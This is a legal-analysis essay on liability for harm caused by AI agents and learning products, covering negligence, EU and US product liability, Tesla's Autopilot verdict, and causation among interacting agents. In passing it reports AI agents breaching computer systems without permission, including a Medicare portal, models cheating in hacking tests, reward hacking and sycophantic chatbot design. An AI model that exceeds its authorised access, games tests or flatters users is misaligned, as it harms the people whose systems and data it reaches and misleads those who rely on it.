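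He allows that a future AI with general, human-like abilities might behave so unexpectedly that nobody could foresee even the kind of harm it would cause. This concession matters more now than it did in 2025, because companies increasingly give a single agent many different tasks. But the tools an agent can use still indicate most of the harm it can do. For example, an agent that controls a stove can start a fire, and one with access to a bank account can lose money. The models in the July test had an open internet connection and were looking for ways into computer systems, so it was easy to foresee that they might get into the wrong one.

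Abungu, building on work by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, argues that AI's opacity and autonomy result from design choices. Many other writers treat them as natural properties that make it hard to find fault with anyone. An engineer who specifies a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee has decided that the source of the beans is someone else's concern. Developers who train a network for accuracy have likewise decided to leave explanation out of the problem. They could have used written rules or small decision trees, which people can read. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that they engineered.

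He considers the objection that everyone in the industry builds systems this way, and replies, correctly, that courts have often found a common practice careless. A more serious difficulty is that the readable alternatives often cannot do the job. No decision tree of a manageable size could run a home from spoken requests, so the real alternative to an opaque agent may be no agent. The argument works better against narrower choices, since the developer could have kept its opaque model and still required somebody to press a button before the stove came on.

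### Does a broad description make everything foreseeable?

If the resident only has to show that an AI agent might injure somebody in some way, every claim will pass the test, including hers. The Law Commission worried about this in the case of its household robot.

Abungu's proposal invites the objection because, at the duty stage, it would have courts treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent. He answers that the rule would cover only personal injury, and that the claimant would still have to prove breach and proximate cause on the facts. In his example, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. The family would not have to show at the duty stage that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error, but they would still lose if the developer had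 designed, tested and released the agent with reasonable care.

This is a good answer on duty but a weaker one on proximate cause, where the developer can still argue that the chain of events was too strange. Abungu proposes no change at that stage because he thinks juries treat both sides fairly there, but he offers little evidence for this. Gabriel Weil, whose work he builds on, would have courts describe the risk broadly at that stage too, which seems the more complete solution.

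Restricting the rule to personal injury keeps it from expanding without limit, but it also excludes the executive who missed her meeting and the applicant who was wrongly refused a loan because of a learned rule. The distinction is defensible, since courts have long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. But much of what AI systems do happens on computers, where people are more likely to lose money or privacy from a mistake than to be physically injured.

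Two other scholars, Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They argue that a duty to prevent harm nobody can foresee will not make anyone more careful. Abungu replies that foreseeability still counts at the later stages, and that a broad duty may encourage general precautions such as more transparent models. That seems right for the home agent, because a lock on the stove protects against misread diary notes and also against failures nobody has thought of.

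If courts do describe harms broadly, fewer cases will depend on whether anyone could have foreseen the fire and more will depend on breach, that is, on what the developer did to prevent it.

### Developers who could find out more

Rane's main concern is that the developer holds most of the evidence on that point. She describes a "foreseeability paradox" in which ordinary users cannot predict how an AI system will go wrong, while the companies that could find out have little incentive to try. Users are at a particular disadvantage because a system that writes like a sensible person leads them to expect sensible behaviour.

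Negligence law has a partial answer. Fault depends on what a reasonable developer should have expected, so a developer that didn't foresee the behaviour has no excuse if reasonable testing would have revealed it. But the claimant has to show what that testing would have found, usually without access to the system or its records. A developer that finds a danger through testing may also be creating evidence against itself.

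Rane proposes that courts start from certain presumptions, including that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour and that AI should not make decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people. A developer could rebut these by publishing thorough studies of how its system behaves, having outsiders test it on realistic uses, letting others check the data, and repeating the review before anyone uses the system for a new purpose. She compares this to the old rule of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the court may infer that the warehouse owner was careless unless the owner can explain what happened.

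Her account of the industry is too bleak. She writes that the main developers of closed models reveal none of their behavioural testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish long reports on their pre-release tests. The problem is that the companies largely choose what to measure and publish. Her second presumption is too broad. In some fields, as Herbosch points out, a properly supervised system does better than people, and not using it might be negligent. The presumption of unpredictability is easier to defend, since the developer is best able to show how its system behaves.

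A claimant who proves that the developer was careless may still be unable to prove that the carelessness harmed her. Herbosch notes that well-made agents also make mistakes. Suppose a carefully built home agent would start four fires a year in a million homes, and a carelessly built one would start six. Two of the six fires are due to carelessness, but nobody can tell which two. Each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that care would have prevented her fire. Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that her claim is more likely true than not, so all six victims could lose. If the careless version started ten fires, the chance would be 60%, and all ten victims could win.

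Some American courts avoid this all-or-nothing result in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Under this approach, each of the six would receive a third of her loss. Herbosch suggests extending the approach to other harm from AI, or shifting the burden of proof as the European Union once proposed. Shifting the burden would also give developers and deployers a good reason to keep detailed logs.

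### AB 316 and the British approach

A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still raise other defences and bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

Under California's AB 316, the developer of the home agent could not escape liability just because the agent acted by itself, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the fire. An argument about superseding causes is harder to classify. The developer could say that the agent taught itself the behaviour, which sounds like the defence the statute forbids, or that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn, which sounds like evidence the statute allows. If judges accept the second wording too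 readily, the statute will have little effect beyond changing how lawyers phrase their arguments.

Britain has no such general statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 explains how existing law may apply, but it does not bind the courts. The Law Commission has raised the more radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that victims could sue the system itself. Herbosch is sceptical, because such a system would need its own money and a human to represent it. If the system had no money or insurance, a victim could win her case and receive nothing, while the developer kept its profits.

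The British rules for self-driving cars are more promising, at least for products with a clear purpose. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company has to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, though she keeps other duties, such as insuring it. This assigns responsibility before anything has gone wrong and gives the nearest human some protection from the kind of blame that Elish describes. Doing the same for a general-purpose agent would be harder, since Parliament would first have to decide what the agent is for.

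### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how these rules might affect a victim. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

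If somebody sued over an incident like this, the claimant's lawyer would describe it as an agent getting into a computer system without permission, while OpenAI's lawyer would describe the exact steps the agent took. On the reasoning in *Hughes*, the court should prefer the broader description. But it would have to judge OpenAI by what the company knew or should have known in June. The UK AI Security Institute's report that models had cheated in all of its hacking tests came out in July, as did Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered other organisations' systems. Those reports would count heavily against a company whose agent did the same thing in October. For the June incident, the most important evidence would probably be OpenAI's own earlier tests and incident records.

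The kind of loss she suffered might be a bigger obstacle to her claim than foreseeability. Someone whose medical records an agent has exposed has usually suffered no bodily injury, so Abungu's broad duty would not help her, and negligence law often restricts claims for purely financial loss. Fault for the months of silence is a simpler question. If people at OpenAI knew of the breach before September, they decided when to tell the government, and the agent's unpredictability would not excuse the delay.

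## Liability and approval for products that change after sale

A negligence claim over the Medicare breach would depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known. Most such evidence is unnecessary under strict product liability, which concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct.

The usual reasons for this are practical. The maker can inspect its factory, or its training runs, and a customer cannot. The maker can also insure itself and add the cost to the price, so that all its customers share a loss that would otherwise fall on one of them. And a firm that pays for every defect has a reason to look for precautions that no court would yet expect of it. (The maker's care still matters in some claims. In many American states, someone who complains about a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is not far from showing that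 the designers were careless.)

A court still has to decide when the product should have been safe, which is traditionally the day the maker released it. That test suits a bottle of ginger beer, since the maker has no part in what gets into the bottle after the customer opens it, but it works badly for a product that learns in use. Such a product may be safe on the day of sale and dangerous five months later, although nobody has damaged or tampered with it.

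### A robot that learns to hurry

Suppose a firm sells a walking robot that carries laundry and meals around the home. When new, it walks at 0.5 metres per second and brakes when a person comes within a metre. Its software keeps adjusting its gait as it works and is rewarded for finishing errands quickly. After five months in one flat, it has learned a long, leaning stride and moves at 1.5 metres per second.

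If the robot loses 1 metre per second of speed for every second of braking, it needs *v*²/2 metres to stop from speed *v*. Its stopping distance was 12.5 centimetres when the robot was new and is now 1.125 metres, so the same braking rule no longer works. The owner's mother, Marta, comes out of the kitchen, and the robot knocks her down and breaks her hip.

Under the European rules of 1985, Marta would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. The robot is plainly a product, though lawyers disputed whether downloaded software is one, because the rules mentioned electricity but not software. Her difficulty would be that a maker escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product was released, and the firm could show that this robot walked slowly when it left the factory.

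Marta's lawyer could reply that the robot was defective from the start because its learning method rewarded speed and set no upper limit on it. A court might well accept this argument under the old rules. But she would have to prove the defect from code, training records and logs that the firm holds, and the 1985 directive gave her no right to see them.

### The claim under the new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules for products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released on 9 December under neither directive until a correction in May 2026. The new directive treats software as a product in its own right, even when a business supplies it free of charge, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

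A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but courts must now also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. The reason, according to one of the directive's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, is that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour does harm. Marta can therefore argue that people are entitled to expect that a robot will not learn to run into them.

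If the maker keeps control of a product after release, the date for judging the product also moves, to when the maker gives up that control. Being able to supply software updates is enough to count as control, so a firm that can send updates to its robots over the internet may stay in control of them for years.

The firm can argue that the defect arose after release, but this defence fails if the defect is due to software within the firm's control or to the lack of an update needed for safety. The firm could reply that "software" means the program it supplied, and that the gait developed later, during five months in a flat. Marta has a good answer, because an update with a speed limit would have prevented the accident and the firm never sent one.

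A maker might try to avoid this liability by selling a robot that learns but that nobody can update. It would then give up control on the day of sale and could again argue that the defect came later, although a court would still have to consider the robot's ability to learn. This could give makers a perverse incentive to sell robots that nobody can repair. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, limits that incentive by requiring security updates for most connected products from December 2027.

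### What Marta has to prove

The burden of proof stays with the claimant, but several rules lighten it:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
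- Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The firm may rebut any of these presumptions. A robot that runs into a person has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, so Marta may never need the last rule. If she does, she won't have to identify which of the robot's parameters changed. How much the rule helps depends on the country. German judges ordinarily want to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that it is "likely" makes a claim easier to prove there, whereas civil claimants in Ireland already had to show only that their case was more probable than not.

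The firm's last defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The firm's own ignorance is not enough. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on equivalent wording in the old directive, holding that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of the industry's usual practice. The new directive also counts knowledge that becomes accessible while the product is still under the maker's control. The defence looks weak for Marta's robot, since researchers were writing about reward hacking in 2016 and the firm may have received data from other homes where robots had started to hurry. A firm whose model had become broadly misaligned in 2024, after training on insecure code, would have had a much better case.

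Member states may deny makers this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely. Hungary restricts it for medicines that patients take as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. Luxembourg also excluded it under the old rules, but at the time of the survey it had made no known public progress towards a new law.

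### Harms and years outside the directive

The new rules cover death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. They drop the old €500 threshold for property damage. But the executive who waited half an hour for the lift and the loan applicant wrongly refused under a learned rule have no claim, because neither has suffered any of these kinds of damage.

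The time limit also fits learning products badly. A claim normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market (25 if the injury is slow to appear). A robot sold in 2027 could learn a harmful gait in 2038, and anyone it then injured would be too late to claim.

The ten-year period restarts only after a "substantial modification". Where product safety law sets no threshold, this means a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that creates or increases a danger. According to a recital, continuous learning can cause such a modification. A claimant in Marta's position in 2038 would therefore want to show that the firm had not foreseen faster gaits, while the firm would, oddly, want to show that it had.

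### National laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive requires governments to turn it into national law and does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. By August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing this, according to Reed Smith. Twelve more countries had drafts, and the other twelve had made little or no visible progress. Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that is easier to satisfy than "excessive difficulties". This may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) noted on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Someone injured by a robot in a country that is late may have to rely on the old national law, read as far as possible in line with the new directive,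 or sue the state for the delay.

The European Commission had meant to pair the directive with an AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. The proposal would have helped people who claim that somebody was at *fault*, by letting courts order disclosure and presume that a proven fault had caused what the AI system did. That could have helped some of the people product liability leaves out, such as the refused loan applicant. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for liability rules to return, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets duties for firms and penalties for breaking them, and does not provide compensation.

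Liability for harm caused during testing is another gap. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before commercial release. Under the new directive, a maker is exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service. A firm that uses an unreleased model in its own business may have put it into service, but a pure test probably does not count. The victim of an accident like the one at the UK AI Security Institute would then have to claim for negligence instead.

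### Is AI a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges have to decide for themselves whether it covers software. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to characters on the Character.AI app, took his own life. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product. It also cited cases in which courts refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, for example when parents blamed a video game for a killing.

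The judge held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to exclude indecent content, and characters designed to imitate human mannerisms. She was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she took the mother's allegations as true. The parties settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

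The distinction is hard to apply to a learned rule. GPT-4o's flattery consisted of words, but it came partly from OpenAI's decision to reward thumbs-up clicks. A claimant would call that a design choice and the company would call it expression, and both descriptions are accurate. The question is already in dispute. The National Law Review describes a group of California cases against OpenAI that allege, among other things, a "sycophantic design". *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports Google's argument in another case that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are unsuitable targets for product liability. If courts accepted that argument, product liability law would give the least coverage to the products that change most.

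Claimants can also win in negligence even if a court declines to apply product liability. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features in March 2026, although the court had declined to extend product liability to them.

### *Benavides* after the verdict

A physical product that contains software clearly counts as a product under liability law, and the dispute is over money. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the case about a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, the driver had pressed the accelerator, which disabled the cruise control's braking, and was reaching for a dropped phone. The Expert Institute reports that the victims' losses came to $129 million, that Tesla owed 33% of this ($42.57 million), and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and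 deter.

Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026). In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which had apparently not ruled by early December. The attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* quotes their brief). That limit would be about $128 million if compensation means Tesla's share, but the $200 million award is already below the limit if it means the victims' full losses.

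Under the new European directive, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million, because only the fault of the injured person or someone she is responsible for can reduce what a maker pays, and the driver was neither. Tesla could have tried to recover part of it from the driver. But the directive covers only compensation, not punitive damages, so the total would have been much smaller than the actual award.

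Congress may settle some of these questions. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. A newer bill by senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI firms but also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those laws might include California's AB 316. None of these proposals had become law by early December. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats,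 who won both chambers in November, are preparing their own liability legislation.

### Weil's case for punitive damages without blame

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil goes further than any of these rulings and argues that courts should treat the development and release of the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. A firm that blasts pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil thinks negligence is too weak for advanced AI because a claimant has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and the most valuable precautions may depend on research that nobody has done yet. A product claim helps only if a court accepts that the system is a product with a defect.

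Compensation alone cannot deter the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe, and a big enough one might leave no court to order payment. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Suppose releasing a system carries a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose there is also a one in 100 chance that the same flaw first causes an accident costing somebody $2 million. For the developer to face the full expected loss of the disaster, the court in the smaller case would have to add $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion in punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, so that they cannot avoid paying by going bankrupt.

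The size of the award depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure:

| Estimated chance of disaster | Expected loss | Punitive damages in the smaller case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $100 million |

Experts disagree about such estimates by more than the table's factor of 100, and a jury would have to choose among them. Weil can answer that leaving the danger out amounts to estimating it at zero, which is worse than a rough guess.

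The law is a more immediate obstacle, because punitive damages normally require serious wrongdoing and Weil wants them even where there is none. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes the orthodox objection that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. In 2003, the US Supreme Court also indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award in *Benavides* is under five times Tesla's share of the compensation, while the one in the example is 500 times the victim's loss.

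### Innovation and insurance

Tesla told the trial court that the verdict would chill innovation, according to Fortune (2025). The argument is weak as a general claim, since a product that is profitable only when other people pay for the injuries it causes may not be worth having. It is stronger where liability could keep a safer technology off the market. Suppose a hospital's doctors miss 20 tumours in every 1,000 scans, two of them through carelessness, and a diagnostic system would miss ten. In negligence, the hospital compensates two patients. If the developer had to pay for every miss, it would compensate ten, although its system misses half as many tumours.

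European product law partly avoids this by requiring a defect, since people are not entitled to expect a scanner that never misses anything. Weil's rule does not require a defect, but he proposes it for the most advanced systems, not for every diagnostic tool. Developers of those systems could still object that they would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit goes to other people. Governments could respond by subsidising the benefit directly, as they do with research, instead of leaving victims uncompensated.

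Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose a million home robots each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an injury that costs €100,000. An insurer can expect about ten claims, or €1 million a year, and will seldom be far wrong. Now suppose instead that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a bad update injures 10,000 people. The average is still €1 million a year, but a year with a bad update costs €1 billion. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so AI risks often look like the second case. The insurer also cannot use last year's claims to set a premium for a robot that has since learned to walk differently.

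An insurers' association joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* in support of Tesla, which suggests that this liability may be hard to insure. But a risk that is hard to insure is no smaller, and if the firm does not bear it, the people it injures do. Weil's case for strict liability holds up fairly well against these objections. His formula for punitive damages is much harder to defend until someone can estimate the chance of disaster more accurately than a jury could guess it.

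### Approving changes in advance

Liability law applies after somebody is hurt, but regulators who approve products before sale have to decide how much a product may change without another review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test each one (including the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way updates reach users), and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use.

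A company might sell a monitor that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate. The monitor catches 90% of cases, and the company plans to retrain it every quarter to reduce false alarms. A new version can go straight to hospitals only if it still catches at least 90% on a test set and raises fewer false alarms than the original. If the company wants the monitor to predict heart attacks a day ahead as well, it has to go back to the FDA.

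A plan of this kind can prevent the gradual decline described earlier, in which each version is only slightly worse than the last, because the pass mark stays fixed. But the maker has to anticipate both the change and the right test for it. Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of readings, 60 would deteriorate without help. The monitor sounds the alarm, the nurses step in, and only 15 deteriorate. The hospital's records now show a 15% risk for that pattern. A version retrained on those records may stop sounding the alarm, and up to 60 of the next 100 such patients would then deteriorate. A test set from before the monitor's release would reveal the problem, but one that the maker refreshes with recent records would understate the risk in the same way, and the new version would pass.

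Approval can also affect a victim's right to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review that generally does not block these claims. The maker of a device that went through full approval could argue that a change made under its plan has the same protection as the original design, even if the change hurt the patient.

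### The AI Act's rules on systems that go on learning

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include programs that score loan applicants or sort job candidates, and AI safety components in some regulated products. The provider, roughly the developer, must put such a system through a conformity assessment before release and again after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system learns in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

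This is looser than the American plan in that the FDA reads and authorises each plan, whereas for most high-risk uses outside regulated products the provider carries out the assessment itself. A bank that builds its own loan-scoring program, for example, would write down which changes it expects and later decide whether a change had gone beyond them.

The Act does deal expressly with feedback loops. Providers of high-risk systems that go on learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and take measures against any loops that remain. The intensive-care monitor would be a clear example. Providers must also keep logs, collect performance data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These duties could reveal an unplanned change, but only if it shows up in something the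 provider measures or in an accident.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system put on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so one that only keeps learning within its original design could remain exempt for a long time.

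The delay also weakens the new liability rules. A court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement, but claimants cannot use the AI Act's high-risk duties for this until the end of 2027 at the earliest. If Marta's accident happens next spring, she will have to rely on the robot's obvious malfunction or on general product safety law.

Once the monitoring duty applies, providers will have to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. A provider can study its own logs for this, but it has no general right to see the logs of firms whose systems interacted with its own.

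## When several systems cause harm together

When several interacting systems hurt someone, each firm may hold only its own part of the record. In his 1996 article, Karnow argued that even a court that had all the records and understood the programs could not say which program, or whose, had legally caused the harm.

### An air traffic system with many authors

His example is Alef, an imagined system that guides aircraft in and out of a region's airports. It consists of many small programs, called agents, which run on aircraft, in control towers, in satellites and on airport vehicles. Aircraft manufacturers wrote some of them, pilots and weather staff wrote others, and Alef writes new ones when it needs them. Agents join and leave all the time, so a flight today may depend on a different set of agents from a flight yesterday.

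Alef handles new problems by comparing them with old ones, and sometimes it uses the wrong comparison. It may learn that collision warnings sound long before a collision is close, and begin to route aircraft nearer to obstacles. It may attribute a sudden loss of height to fuel trouble when the aircraft has just had a near miss. Engineers can forbid each mistake once they know about it, but Karnow thought enough prohibitions would make the system useless.

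Suppose an aircraft under Alef's control hits a mountain. A court first looks for causes in fact, usually with the "but for" test, and then chooses the legal or "proximate" cause from among them. To show how much depends on that choice, Karnow imagines a factory that tests matches in a fireproof room full of inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in and a lit match destroys the building. The fire needed both the match and the oxygen, but people would blame the leak, presumably because lighting matches was normal there.

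Courts decide whom to hold responsible partly by asking who should have foreseen the harm and could have prevented it. Karnow argued that they would have no basis for deciding this with Alef, because nobody would have foreseen the particular error, and no single agent would have lasted long enough, or done enough by itself, to be singled out as the cause. He described error in such a system as "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements".

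The point about foreseeability is weaker than it looks, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, as they did with the boy and the paraffin lamp, and a crash is the obvious danger of a program that directs aircraft. Karnow's own footnotes weaken the rest of the argument. He cites a California drowning case involving a victim who could not swim, poor supervision of the children, a failure to call for help and a kick that put the victim in the water. He notes that any or all of the people involved could be liable, although no one cause would have been fatal alone. A court only has to find somebody who was one of the causes and whom the law makes answerable.

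### Which forecasts have held

Karnow expected people to use agents for their judgement and let them make decisions. People now do this, though it took about thirty years instead of the ten he predicted. He also expected agents to change as they worked, and those that write their own notes and tools do. He expected some of their decisions to be destructive in ways nobody intended, and the Medicare breach was a fairly mild example.

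His forecast that results would come from many authors' agents interacting has been only partly right. Trading programs from different firms already interact this way. But in the best-known agent incidents of 2026 the agents came from a single company, as did the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that coordinated in July, so a victim of those agents would know whom to sue.

The agents of 2026 run on neural networks, but Karnow wrongly expected the unpredictable programs to come from research on reasoning by analogy. He wrote that neural networks posed no serious conceptual difficulty for the law, because each worked only on its own narrow task and anyone who used it for another would be to blame.

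### Would the fire have happened anyway?

Suppose the power cable under a street can safely carry 100 kilowatts and the houses are using 40. Two firms run agents that charge electric cars there at night, and neither firm knows about the other. One night both agents start charging, the combined load overheats the cable, and a fire damages a neighbour's house.

| | Each agent adds | Total load | Load without one agent | Fire without that agent? |
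|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fleets | 70 kW | 180 kW | 110 kW | Yes |
| Small fleets | 40 kW | 120 kW | 80 kW | No |

If the fleets are large, the fire would have happened even if one of the agents had been absent, so neither firm is a cause under the "but for" test. If the fleets are small, the fire would not have happened without both agents, so each firm counts as a cause of the whole fire, even though either fleet alone would have been harmless.

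American courts dealt with the problem of the large fleets long ago, in cases where two fires merged and burned a property that either fire alone would have destroyed. They hold a wrongdoer liable if his fire was a substantial factor in the damage. The small fleets are harder because perhaps neither firm was careless, even though both agents caused the fire. Each firm tested its agent and kept well below the cable's limit. If neither was careless, the neighbour would recover nothing from either in negligence. Karnow looked for the gap in liability in causation, but with interacting systems the gap may more often arise because no one was careless.

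The sums above also depend on one agent doing the same without the other. Suppose each agent monitors the load on the cable and charges more cars when it detects spare capacity. Without agent A, agent B might have added 70 kilowatts and burned the cable anyway. An expert would have to simulate the night without A, many times if B's choices are partly random. If the cable burns in 400 of 1,000 runs, there is a 60% chance that A's absence would have prevented the fire, which is enough for a civil court, but if it burns in 600, the chance is 40% and the claim against A may fail. The expert needs B's exact version and memory from that night, so she cannot run the test if B has gone on learning and its developer kept no copy.

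### Two hunters and a drug

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men out hunting fired carelessly towards a third, and a shot hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both men liable unless one could prove that he had not fired that shot. Karnow stresses that the court still required causation. It moved the burden of proof to the defendants, whom it thought better placed to know what had happened. Later courts have not often done the same.

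This rule would fit a case in which two charging firms were careless, but only one of their agents sent the command that burned the cable and the neighbour could not tell which. The firms have the logs, and a firm that kept none could not clear itself. But the rule applies only to a small group of defendants who were all careless. Karnow cites a later decision that refused to extend it to many asbestos manufacturers. If 50 firms each had an agent on the network and only one agent was responsible, the rule would make 49 firms pay for harm they did not cause.

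*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved many companies that had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. A daughter could rarely find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to claim from each company she sued according to its share of the market, unless the company could prove that it had not made those pills. A company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million loss.

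That was reasonable because the pills were alike, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the injuries. But learned rules differ. Suppose vendor A supplies 80% of the agents in a market and vendor B 20%, but B's agents fail ten times as often. B's agents will cause 200 accidents for every 80 that A's cause. If liability followed market share, A would pay for 80% of the damage despite causing only 29% of the accidents. A court could weight the shares by failure rate, but the rates may change with every update, and agents that learn in use may fail at different rates for different customers. A California court declined to use market shares even for asbestos, because the products were not interchangeable.

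When two defendants are liable for the same harm, a court may hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim can then collect the whole sum from either, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the neighbour has lost $200,000 and one charging firm is bankrupt, the other pays the full $200,000. This is hard on a firm that played a small part, but somebody has to bear the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay, and the neighbour did not choose which agents used her street's cable. The rule helps her only if she can show that at least one firm is liable.

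### Connected products in European law

The European Union's new product liability directive allows joint and several liability and has rules for products that work together. Suppose the robot that knocked Marta down sees badly in the dark, and the flat's automatic lights had learned to ignore the robot and went off as it crossed the hall.

If the robot's maker supplied the lights or agreed to the connection, the lights count as a component of the robot. The maker is then liable for damage caused by a defect in them. The lighting company is also liable if its defective lights made the robot defective, and Marta can then claim full compensation from either firm.

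If the owner bought the lights separately and the robot's maker had no part in connecting them, Marta has to show that the robot itself or the lights themselves were defective. The court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the robot. A maker of home robots can expect some homes to have automatic lights, so a robot that is dangerous in the dark is probably defective.

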